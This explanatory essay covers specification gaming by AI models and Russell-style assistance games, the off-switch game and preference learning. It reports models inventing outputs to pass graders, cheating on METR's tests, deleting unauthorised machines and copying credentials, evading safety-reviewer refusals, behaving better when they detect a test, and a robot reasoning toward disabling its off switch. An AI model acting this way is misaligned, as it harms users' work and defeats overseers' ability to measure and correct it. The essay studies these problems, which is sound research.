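- It might delete a colleague's unfinished work because that work was making a test fail. It has then read the instruction too permissively, since the programmer asked for the result but never authorised this way of getting it.

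Only the agent that reads a request narrowly follows it literally, as the broom did. An agent that games a test may have all the information it needs about what the programmer wanted, and a permissive agent goes beyond the words of the request.

### Gaming in eight test settings

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its developers or users did not intend. In a data-entry task, one instruction file is empty, and the model knows that the automatic check looks only for an answer in the right format. It games the task if it makes up an answer without reporting the empty file. In a sales task, there are too few genuine sales to meet a quota, and the model games the task if it records an invalid sale to reach it. A customer-service model should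 send every customer a link for rating the conversation, so the measure is how much more often it omits the link for angry customers than for friendly ones. In two programming settings, one test requires a wrong output, so only an incorrect program can pass every test. The remaining settings are an email assistant that can hide a message recommending its replacement, and two kinds of multiple-choice question.

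Every leading model tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often.

One run suggests that misunderstanding was not the cause. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that an article it had to summarise was missing, read the scoring program, and then invented a summary in the format that the program would accept. The model's own text mentioned the missing article, which a helpful assistant would have reported. Cases like this support Yudkowsky's distinction, since the model had the relevant knowledge but that knowledge did not determine what it did.

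To look for a cause, Nishimura-Gasparian and McCarthy compared four pairs of open models before and after reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through a problem before answering. Gaming increased in all four pairs, by between 32% and 170% relative to the original rate. The smallest increase was in a pair whose earlier model had already learned from examples of other models' reasoning. Averaged across models, the rate rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others, which is consistent with developers doing much of this training on mathematics and code.

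Part of the rise may reflect greater skill, because some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to game them. The later models also wrote more often about how they could score well, which could mean that they reasoned about it more or only that they put more of their reasoning into words. Giving a model more time to reason had a weaker effect. All six models gamed more at high effort than at low, though the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model also had at least one setting where more effort reduced gaming.

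Two remedies helped. When the researchers told models to skip a data-entry task that they could not solve, gaming fell below 3% for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7%. Letting models opt out worked less well in the programming settings. When the researchers told models not to use the exploit in each setting, the rate fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. It fell almost to zero in the sales task but only slightly in the programming ones.

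In some settings, a sentence of plain English can remove most of the gaming. This supports Barnett's view, because no such sentence would have helped the owner of the Outcome Pump. But the researchers knew which exploit to forbid, and they expect a smaller effect in real use, where nobody has a full list of exploits.

Some of the settings are also open to dispute. A model that picks a wrong answer after learning that the grader will reward it has arguably followed the user's instructions. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues accept that they may have missed some ambiguities, but reply that in most settings at least one model rarely games. This shows that the intended behaviour was achievable, but the instructions may still have been unclear to some of the models that behaved otherwise.

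### Cheating that distorts the measurement

In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reported that it had detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness, the software that lets a model act on a computer. METR counted it as cheating when a model improved its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. In some cases, Sol obtained hidden information about how METR would grade its work.

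METR wanted to estimate Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours (with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400) if the attempts that involved cheating were left out. METR regards none of these figures as a robust measurement. The score had worked as a proxy for ability until the model found other ways to raise it.

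METR believes the prompts in its harness and the exact wording of its tasks also affect how often a model cheats, so Sol's record applies to those conditions. METR's independence is also open to question because it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### Reading permission into a request

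OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's report on its safety tests of the model, describes a different failure that occurred within the company. A user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines, simulated computers on a remote server, naming each one. Sol could not find those names where it looked. Without asking the user, it chose three other machines, stopped the processes running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might be lost, and it stopped after the user objected.

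A more literal system would have done less harm here, because it would have reported that the three machines were not there. Sol instead acted on a guess about what the user was trying to achieve. In another case, a user asked Sol to keep a data-processing job running, and Sol searched for stored login credentials and copied them to another machine without authorisation.

OpenAI attributes such behaviour partly to eagerness to finish the task and partly to treating actions as allowed "unless they're explicitly and unambiguously prohibited". If an agent reads instructions this way, its user has to foresee and forbid every harmful shortcut, much like the owner of the Outcome Pump, even though the agent understands English.

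To estimate how often this happens, OpenAI took the opening parts of real coding sessions by its staff and had Sol and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, continue them with simulated tools. Another model graded the results for severity from 0 to 4. Sol reached level 3, which covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI says the absolute rates were low and that it has never seen Sol reach level 4, which involves a broader misaligned plan. The simulation was fairly realistic but not perfect. When a judge model was asked to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time; 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

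An agent can read its instructions too permissively or too narrowly, and reducing one error can increase the other. OpenAI had given earlier models extra cautionary prompts to stop them overwriting users' work, but it trained GPT-5.6 to manage without them to make it more autonomous. On a test of whether models avoid such overwriting, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.88. OpenAI also has a test for the opposite fault, in which an agent asks for confirmation although the task is clear and no policy requires it. The system card reports how well a monitoring system detects this fault but not how often it occurs, so there is much less evidence about reading too narrowly than about reading too permissively.

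Some accidents fall outside the three failures. After the release, OpenAI told The Decoder that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files in "a handful" of cases when it had unrestricted access to a computer. The model had tried to redirect a temporary folder and accidentally wiped the user's home folder, which OpenAI called an honest mistake. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* connects users' complaints with the system card's warning about overreach. That connection is uncertain, because users who lose a folder can't tell from the loss alone whether the agent made a slip or wrongly assumed it had permission.

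### Newer models

The results improved quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) compares Sol with its successor on several new tests. The first three rows below give results at the highest reasoning effort.

| Behaviour tested | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Working around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Trying to get past a safety reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
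| Attacking a planted shortcut during a very hard security task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Causing an unintended outcome in a workplace task | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with rules on when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% |

OpenAI built the first two tests after it finished training Astra, so the model cannot have learned the answers. OpenAI attributes the results to changes throughout training, including many examples of how its written principles apply in practice. In a simulation of internal coding work, Astra also received about 53% fewer flags at severity 3 or above.

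The fall in flags is weaker evidence than the table, because some of the fall could come from Astra revealing less in its reasoning. OpenAI's monitor identifies misaligned behaviour by reading the model's written reasoning, and the same card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. OpenAI also warns that the zeros do not show that Astra would respect every restriction elsewhere, and in the simulation Astra still used privileged access without clear approval.

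Results from outside the companies show that the improvement is uneven. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of leading models. Its gaming test covered 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. GPT-6.2 Astra gamed 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* adds 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. It also reports that Gray Swan says it pays for these public assessments itself and keeps editorial control.

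Gray Swan's category is broader than specification gaming. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and did not report the deletion. This is closer to Sol's deletion of the wrong machines than to cheating on a test.

### From test rates to ordinary use

Test designers look for situations in which a model is likely to misbehave. In the programming settings of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, no honest solution passes every test, whereas most everyday requests have an honest solution. A 50% rate of misbehaviour in such settings therefore does not mean that half of a user's tasks will go wrong. Although METR had found record levels of cheating in Sol on difficult software tasks, Sol misreported completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's simulation of ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

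The choice of scenarios can also change how models compare. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tied in Gray Swan's test, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that on another benchmark, still in development, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%.

Tests may also understate the problem if models behave better when they see signs of being tested. peralice took a scenario with a planted opportunity to cheat and added a line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single scenario, and peralice calls it very tentative. But METR had already warned, in its report on Sol, that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour could mean that models had learned to avoid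 detection. People who give an agent ordinary work do not usually announce a test, so Fable 5.2's 34% rate is probably more relevant to them than the 7%, although few everyday tasks contain such an obvious opportunity to cheat.

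## Learning the objective from human behaviour

In OpenAI's workplace tests, GPT-5.6 Sol caused fewer unintended outcomes when it had rules on when to ask the user. Russell's alternative to the standard model is meant to give machines a reason to ask even without such rules.

### Three principles and a shared payoff

*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* sets out the design in three principles:

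- The machine has a single objective, which is to satisfy human preferences as fully as it can.
- At the start, it does not know for certain what those preferences are.
- Whatever it learns about them comes ultimately from human behaviour.

Russell counts almost anything people do as behaviour, including requests, permissions, inaction and the objects they have made. An unbroken vase in a busy room, for example, suggests that somebody values it. The design is unusual because the machine is uncertain about its objective. Since the 1980s, AI researchers have built machines that handle uncertainty about the state of the world and the effects of their actions, but most researchers still assumed that the objective was fully known.

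An *assistance game* puts the principles into mathematical form. In the simplest version, a person and a machine act in the same world and receive the same payoff. The person knows the payoff function. The machine does not, so it gives a probability to each function the person might have and revises those probabilities as it watches her. (Versions with several people also need a rule for combining their preferences.)

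Suppose the cyclist's app assigns a 50% probability that she mainly wants quiet and a 50% probability that she mainly wants speed. In its model, a rider who wants quiet takes the canal path on 90% of evenings, and a rider who wants speed takes it on 20%. Tonight she takes the canal. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she wants quiet rises to (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 82%. A second canal ride raises it to 95%. These results depend on the 90% and 20% figures, which describe how a rider's goals lead to her actions. The app's designers had to assume those figures because the app has not observed them.

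Earlier work on inferring a reward function from behaviour, known as inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that the person acts as if no machine were present. In an assistance game, she can adapt her behaviour to the machine. The cyclist might ride along the canal on the first evening, although she is late, so that the app learns she likes that route. The app should then interpret her ride as a way of showing her preference as well as of reaching her destination.

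Russell lists several results for machines that solve such games. Under certain assumptions about its initial probabilities, the machine leaves the person no worse off than she would be without it. It tends to avoid changing things whose value it doesn't know. Even a machine that knows nothing about her preferences will take actions that give her more options. The most important result for control concerns the off switch.

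### The off-switch game

A household robot is deciding whether to throw out a pile of old papers. It estimates an 80% chance that its owner will be glad, which would be worth +10 to her, and a 20% chance that she needs something in the pile, which would be worth −20. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a robot in this position three choices. It can act at once, bypassing her control; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

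| Robot's choice | If the action is good (80%) | If the action is bad (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a reliable person | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Wait for a person who errs with probability *e* | 10(1 − *e*) | −20*e* | 8 − 12*e* |

Waiting for a reliable person to decide is worth 8, twice as much as acting, because she allows the good action and stops the bad one. The robot doesn't need a built-in tendency to obey in order to choose waiting, because it is trying to maximise her payoff and her decision contains information about that payoff.

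A robot that ignored this information and averaged its uncertainty into a single estimate of +4 would instead have a reason to disable the off switch, because being switched off could mean losing that value. Averaging is harmless when the robot can never learn more about its objective. It goes wrong here because the robot could learn from the owner's decision which case it is in.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result for a person who always decides correctly. The advantage of waiting over the best alternative is the smaller of the expected gain from good outcomes and the expected loss from bad ones. In the example these are 8 and 4, so the advantage is 4. The advantage is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks both kinds of outcome are possible. The theorem closely resembles a standard result in decision theory, that free information cannot make a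 rational decision-maker worse off in expectation.

The owner may also make mistakes. If she errs with probability *e* in either case, she lets the good action through with probability 1 − *e* and the bad one with probability *e*. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 10(1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20*e* = 8 − 12*e*. Acting is still worth 4, so waiting is better only while *e* is below one third. At *e* = ½, her decisions are unrelated to the value of the action, and waiting is worth only 2.

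Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a machine's refusal to defer to a person is not always a fault. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery with no adult on board. The car has fairly good information about what it should do and the toddler would be a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

They also consider a more realistic pattern of error, in which the person is more likely to decide wrongly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of waiting is

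$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that she lets the robot proceed, $\pi'$ is how quickly that probability rises with the action's value, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is attractive when the robot is very unsure and her decisions follow the action's value closely, but not when the robot is confident and she often overrules it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later solved the game for any robot belief and any pattern of human error, and described the original assumptions about both as typically unrealistic.

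A designer might try to guarantee deference by making the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this made the robot more likely to defer but less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. A robot with no information about its owner's preferences could not pick a sensible action to propose.

### Choices that no single ranking explains

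The owner in the off-switch game has a definite value for the action, even when she misjudges it, but real people may not always have definite values. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported experiments in which people chose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they had rejected. Other researchers have replicated this finding, called *preference reversal*.

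For example, one gamble might offer a 90% chance of £10 and another a 15% chance of £60, so both are worth £9 on average. Many people would choose the safer gamble, but if asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each one, they might say £8 for the safer gamble and £12 for the riskier. A common explanation for this reversal is that naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws attention to the odds.

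These answers form a cycle. The person prefers the safer gamble to the riskier one, considers the riskier one as good as £12, prefers £12 to £8, and considers £8 as good as the safer gamble. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to give the safer gamble a higher score than itself. An assistant that learned from her choices would buy her the safer gamble, while one that learned from her prices would buy the riskier one. More data of the same kind would make each assistant more confident without resolving the disagreement.

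Incomplete preferences cause a different problem. The woman who cannot rank a job abroad against living near an ageing parent will eventually take the job or turn it down, and an observer may read her decision as a preference. Having no preference also differs from being indifferent. A small pay rise would settle the matter for someone who was indifferent, but it might not settle it for her.

The off-switch game does not naturally accommodate such a person. If she cannot rank the action against doing nothing, its value to her is neither above nor below zero, and she cannot express this by pressing the switch or leaving it alone. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) instead has the person send the machine messages about her preferences, and covers both limited rationality and options that cannot be compared. Messages help because they could in principle include "I can't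 compare these".

### One behaviour and two opposite goals

Even a person with complete and consistent preferences makes mistakes, so a machine that learns from her has to separate what she wants from how well she pursues it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that a machine cannot do this from behaviour alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by two components, a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*. The planner converts the reward function into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's skill, biases and lapses. A machine observes only the behaviour, *p*(*R*), and has to recover *R* from it. To make this task as easy as possible, they assume that the machine is told what the person would do in every situation.

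Two accounts could explain a chess player who wins most of her games but sometimes blunders. The ordinary account is that she wants to win and plans fairly well. The opposite account is that she wants to lose, but her planner reverses any goal it receives and pursues the reversed goal fairly well. Both accounts predict every move she makes, including the blunders, so watching any number of further games would not help the machine choose between them.

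Any planner *p* has a negative, −*p*, which responds to a reward function the way *p* responds to that function's negative. Then −*p*(−*R*) equals *p*(*R*), so the pairs (*p*, *R*) and (−*p*, −*R*) always produce the same behaviour. In fact, any reward function fits any behaviour when it is paired with a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour regardless.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds only a short instruction to that program, so the account in which the chess player wants to lose is about as simple as the one in which the player wants to win.

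Other absurd accounts are among the simplest. One is that the player has no goals and just makes these moves. Another is that she is perfectly rational and her only goal is to make exactly the moves she makes. Either needs only a description of her behaviour plus a few lines of code. A sensible observer's account must also specify how strong each of her biases is in different situations. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, more strongly for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would include thousands of such details, so it is probably much longer than the absurd ones.

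They prove that the absurd accounts are close to the simplest possible if the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. Nobody has a formal definition of "sensible", so they can only argue, not prove, that the sensible account is longer. The reversed account shows, without relying on that argument, that a preference for simplicity cannot be used to distinguish a goal from its opposite.

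The result also affects the off switch, because a machine that had settled on the reversed account would expect its owner to stop good actions and allow bad ones. In the example with the papers, it would set *e* at 1 and value waiting at −4. It would then act without her permission, believing that it was helping her.

Few people would design such a machine on purpose, and the chess player who wants to lose is an absurd example, but a milder version of the mistake is easy to make. An app may have data showing that its user wants to sleep more and also that she scrolls through videos until two in the morning. It has to treat the scrolling as either a preference or a lapse, and both explanations fit the data.

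### Mistaking means for ends

Behaviour can mislead even when the person makes no mistakes. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, begin with the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables, an assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them but eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

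This looks like a minor error, but Marklund and colleagues show that it can be ruinous. Their main example has three states:

- In the *common state*, the machine earns 0 at each step. When it tries to leave, it succeeds with only a small probability, ε, and reaches the instrumental goal.
- At the *instrumental goal*, it loses 1 at each step. It can stay there or move on to the terminal goal.
- At the *terminal goal*, it earns a large reward, *M*, and then returns to the common state.

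The best policy is always to keep moving, and the worst is to reach the instrumental goal and stay there. For example, if *M* is 100 and ε is 1%, a machine that keeps moving waits about 100 steps for each large reward and earns 0.97 per step on average.

Now suppose the designers' reward function is correct except that it gives the instrumental goal a score of 5 instead of −1. This is only a twentieth of the score for the terminal goal, but under this function staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step, while continuing to move earns 1.03. The machine therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 at every step. Any score above about 1 for the instrumental goal would have the same effect.

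Reward learning can produce this mistake because people choose with the future in mind. Suppose someone compares two clips of the machine, one ending in the common state and the other at the instrumental goal. She will prefer the second because it ends one step away from the large reward. The usual method applies the Bradley–Terry formula as if she had compared only the rewards earned within each clip, so it credits the instrumental goal with a reward that the machine has yet to earn.

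Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps from the same starting point, and enough comparisons link all the states, the method learns how promising each state is instead of how rewarding it is. With the numbers above, it would place the instrumental goal 97.1 points above the common state and the terminal goal 99.0 points above it. A machine trained on these scores would gain almost nothing by going on to the terminal goal, and would face a long wait afterwards. Longer clips produce a mixture of the two quantities, but even a small fixed weight on how promising a state is traps the machine if *M* is large enough and ε small enough.

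The failure requires an environment where the real goal is hard to revisit and some stage on the way to it is easy to occupy, even though that stage is worth little in itself. The 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* meets both conditions. A player climbs a ladder on the way to a key that completes the level. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained a system on a learned reward for this game, and the system climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

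Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. Human therapists ask such patients to resist the urge for a minute, then for longer and longer. A reward learned from transcripts of their sessions may give credit for each minute of resistance. An AI therapist trained on this reward could keep asking for only one minute, since a cured patient would leave and the credit would stop. Marklund and colleagues say their definition of the mistake is probably too strict to hold exactly in practice, and they do not demonstrate the failure in a current language model.

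### Assumptions, other evidence and questions

People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their result applies to human observers too, so people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* and suggest that designers look for a small set to build into machines. One assumption might be that a chess player who groans after a move probably regrets it.

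Many systems assume that people choose the best option most of the time and otherwise err at random. This assumption rules out the explanation that a chess player who loses wanted to lose. But human errors are often systematic, and a system that assumes errors are random will treat a regular lapse, such as scrolling until two in the morning, as a strong preference.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, tested such assumptions in a building task based on the video game Minecraft. They trained eight models of human players and compared them with real players. After ten minutes, the real players had completed 80% of a house on average. Two models that assumed near-optimal play completed 99% and 100%, and predicted individual actions badly. Models that only imitated recorded players completed 30% to 41%, apparently because their small errors accumulated. Models that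 combined imitation with planning came closest to the real players, at 66% to 75%.

Designers can therefore do much better than assuming that people are perfectly rational. But Laidlaw and colleagues showed each player a blueprint of the house to build, so they knew the goal and could measure how people pursued it. Outside such experiments, nobody can specify for a machine what a person wants from life, and what the machine has learned about human error in simple tasks may not hold in important ones.

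A machine can also draw on several kinds of evidence. If the chess player says that she wants to win, celebrates her victories and pays for lessons, it would be perverse to conclude that she wants to lose. But speech is also behaviour, and a sufficiently strange planner could do all of these things while wanting to lose. The additional evidence helps only if the machine assumes that people usually mean what they say and that their various actions serve the same goals. These mild assumptions would usually be enough to settle the direction of a preference, though not its strength.

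Asking is often the most direct way to get such evidence, and a question could separate Alice's enjoyment from her concern for her health. The robot with the papers gains 4 by waiting for a reliable answer, so it should ask if the burden of the interruption on its owner is less than 4 and act at once if it is more. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) builds an assistant that makes this kind of comparison. It treats conversation as an assistance game in which the user's intention is a sentence in ordinary language, and users can set the penalties for reading a question, writing an answer or receiving the wrong help. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) values a question by how far the answer moves the model's probabilities towards the user's actual goal.

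Asking does not guarantee a good result. According to *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), language models often pick one plausible reading of an ambiguous request instead of asking which one is right. In its tests of Llama and Qwen models, the models' main difficulty was answering correctly after the clarification. Questions also work best when the user knows the answer. The woman deciding about the job abroad may not have one, and someone whose preferences reverse may give a different answer if the machine asks for a price instead of a choice.

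### When the machine has little left to learn

A robot in the off-switch game defers to the person because it expects to learn something from them, so its reason to defer should shrink as it learns. Critics of the approach can cite the original theorems, in which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the advantage of deferring falls to zero as the robot's uncertainty does. If the robot is certain of the action's value, deferring is optimal only when the person never makes mistakes.

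The papers illustrate how quickly the acceptable human error rate falls as the robot grows more confident. When the robot is 80% sure that the action is good, it should wait for anyone who errs less than a third of the time. At 95%, the person's error rate must be below 9.5%. At 99%, it must be below 2%, and at 99.9%, below 0.2%, a rate few people achieve on anything complicated.

If the robot's confidence is justified and it really is right 99.9% of the time, it will usually serve its owner better by ignoring her mistakes, at least when only the outcome matters. She may also want to make the decision herself, but that preference would have to be part of the payoff. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that even a machine that knows a person's preferences perfectly may lack some fact that she knows, which gives it another reason to consult her. That reason will probably weaken as machines come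 to know more than the people they serve.

The objection is much stronger when the confidence is unjustified. The cyclist's app multiplies its odds that she wants quiet by 4.5 with each canal ride, so five rides take it above 99.9%. But if roadworks have closed the other routes all week, those rides are no evidence of her preferences. The app is almost certain only because its designers assumed that a rider who wants speed would rarely use the canal. If she objects to its choice of route, its estimate gives it strong grounds for treating her objection as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann's result makes this worse, since some errors about a person's goals never cause a failed prediction.

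Designers can reduce the danger by including more possibilities at the start, such as "she rides here because she has to", and by never letting any probability reach zero. The machine then learns more slowly and is somewhat less useful, but it can still be corrected. If preferences change, the machine would also keep having something new to learn.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another gap in the basic game, which is that the robot can learn about the person's preferences only from her decision at the switch. If it could learn about them in some other way, it might do best to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. Uncertainty therefore gives a machine a reason to learn from people, but its reason to leave them in control also depends on whether they are its best source of information.

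### From toy games to Minecraft and conversation

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in tiny worlds, where the machine had to distinguish fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A player builds a house to a plan on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 spaces, each holding one of ten block types, including air. An assistant helps without seeing the plan. Both score a point when either of them places or removes a block correctly, and both lose a point when either makes a mistake.

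A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this. Early in training, the assistant's guesses were usually wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own correct blocks helped slightly, but the researchers warned that this could be dangerous because it might give the assistant a reason to stop the player from building and place the blocks itself.

The AssistanceZero method separates the two things the assistant has to learn. One part of a neural network predicts the player's goal and next actions, and a search procedure like those in Go programs uses the predictions to choose what to do. With a simulated player, the assistant built 26% of the house and cut the player's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper, as in the first stage of a typical RLHF process, saved only about four actions.

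Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human assistant. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built a wall too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it would remove the rest.

This is good evidence that a machine can act usefully while still unsure of its goal, even when there are far too many possible goals to list. It is weaker evidence that the method beats current practice with language models, because Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare it with a full RLHF system, which would have been hard to apply to the game. They also did not test whether the assistant would accept being switched off. The study was also limited to goals that were houses, and to players who knew exactly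 which house they wanted.

They outline how to apply the idea to language models. The moves would be chat messages, and the goals written descriptions of tasks. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions, because it couldn't see the description. It would have less reason to deceive the user, because the judge could see the description. However, someone would still have to write the descriptions, and the judge's score would again be a proxy, so the difficulties of specifying an objective would return during training.

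Several projects in 2026 developed parts of this plan. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* removes details from complete requests and trains an assistant to recover the lost value by questioning a simulated user, whose patience may run out. *One More Turn, Less Regret* introduces a benchmark that measures how much value a model loses, compared with a strong reference strategy, by asking too little or too much. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* gives its assistant an imperfect model of the simulated user, since no real assistant will have a perfect one. Such tests depend on simulated users with definite intentions, which makes them easier than many real conversations.

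*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi, Russell and colleagues, 2026) studies a game that a person and an assistant repeat over many rounds. In each round the person knows what she currently wants and takes an action. The assistant sees only the action, responds, and then learns how well the two of them did. With just ten possible preferences and ten actions each, there are 10²⁰ pairs of strategies, too many to try them all.

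Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient methods by which the person and the assistant can approach about 63% (exactly 1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a higher fraction, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. The average shortfall per round from the 63% mark tends to zero as the number of rounds grows, and it shrinks faster if the two agree on a code in advance.

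The guarantee requires the person to follow a learning algorithm of her own, which few people would do. It also allows her preferences to change from round to round, but only in a sequence fixed before the game begins. If her preferences can depend on earlier rounds, including the assistant's actions, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on how well any assistant can learn to help her.

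## Preferences that change within one life

Suppose the cyclist's app has recorded her riding home along the canal for years, and then she starts taking the main road. At least five things could explain the change.

- Noise: she was tired this week and kept tapping the wrong route. If the app asked her again, she would choose the canal.
- Learning: she has found out that the canal path floods in winter. She wants the same kind of ride as before but has a new belief about where to get it.
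- Maturing: at 25 she liked having the path to herself after dark. At 40 she cares more about security and prefers street lamps and passing people.
- Adaptation to circumstances: the council closed the path for two years. Now that it has reopened, she says she never liked it much.
- Change of fundamental values: a friend dies on the main road, and she decides that cyclists ought to ride there in numbers until the council makes it safe. A quiet ride no longer matters to her.

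The app's records look much the same in all five cases, but it should respond to them differently. It should ignore the slips, and it should learn about flooding instead of concluding that she likes lorries. Only the last three are preference changes in the full sense, lasting changes in what she wants from a ride. Real cases also mix the categories, since the friend's death probably taught her something about the road too.

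### Asking the same question again

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how much people's moral choices vary over a few days. Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Each patient had eight features, including the number of dependent children, the years of life the transplant would add and any past violent crimes. Each session had 60 choices. Six cases came back twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people would not recognise them. The results cover 404 people who completed at least three sessions, of whom 132 completed all five. An earlier study with the same design, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues' *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), had fewer than 50 participants.

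*Response instability* is how often a person departs from her own usual answer to a case. If she sees a case ten times and picks patient A eight times, her instability on it is 20%. Average instability ranged from about 6% to 20%, depending on the case. It was lowest when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and higher when the features were more evenly balanced. People who weighed many features, or who took longer to decide, wavered more, so carelessness can't explain all of the instability.

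*Model instability* is change in the rule behind a person's answers. For each session, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model that predicted the person's choices from the patients' features. They then measured how often the models from two sessions picked the same patient in 10,000 new cases, adjusting for chance. If two models agree on 85% of cases and chance alone would give 50%, the score is 0.7, because the models agree on 35 percentage points more than chance, out of a possible 50. Scores tended to fall slightly as the time between sessions grew (correlation −0.12).

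The two kinds of instability usually occurred together, and both made people harder to predict. Neural networks each trained on one person's choices had error rates 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both ways than for people who were stable in both. People with only one kind of instability had error rates about 11 points lower than those with both, with no significant difference between the two kinds. A version of the language model GPT-2, trained on everybody's answers together, had a gap of only 5 points between the most and least stable groups, but it predicted every group less accurately than the individual networks did.

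Some of this error is unavoidable. If someone gives her less usual answer 20% of the time, even a perfect model of her will mispredict that often. Noise also produces some model instability, since a model fitted to 60 inconsistent answers will differ slightly each time. For three of the four sessions tested, predictions for the doubly unstable group became worse the further a choice was from the session used for training, which is stronger evidence of real change.

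Even a real shift can be hard to interpret. People whose answers to the repeated cases were stable tended to rely on fewer features over the sessions. If they were working out what mattered to them, a machine should follow their later choices, but if they were tired and saving effort, it should follow the earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show which explanation is right, and recommend also asking people for their reasons.

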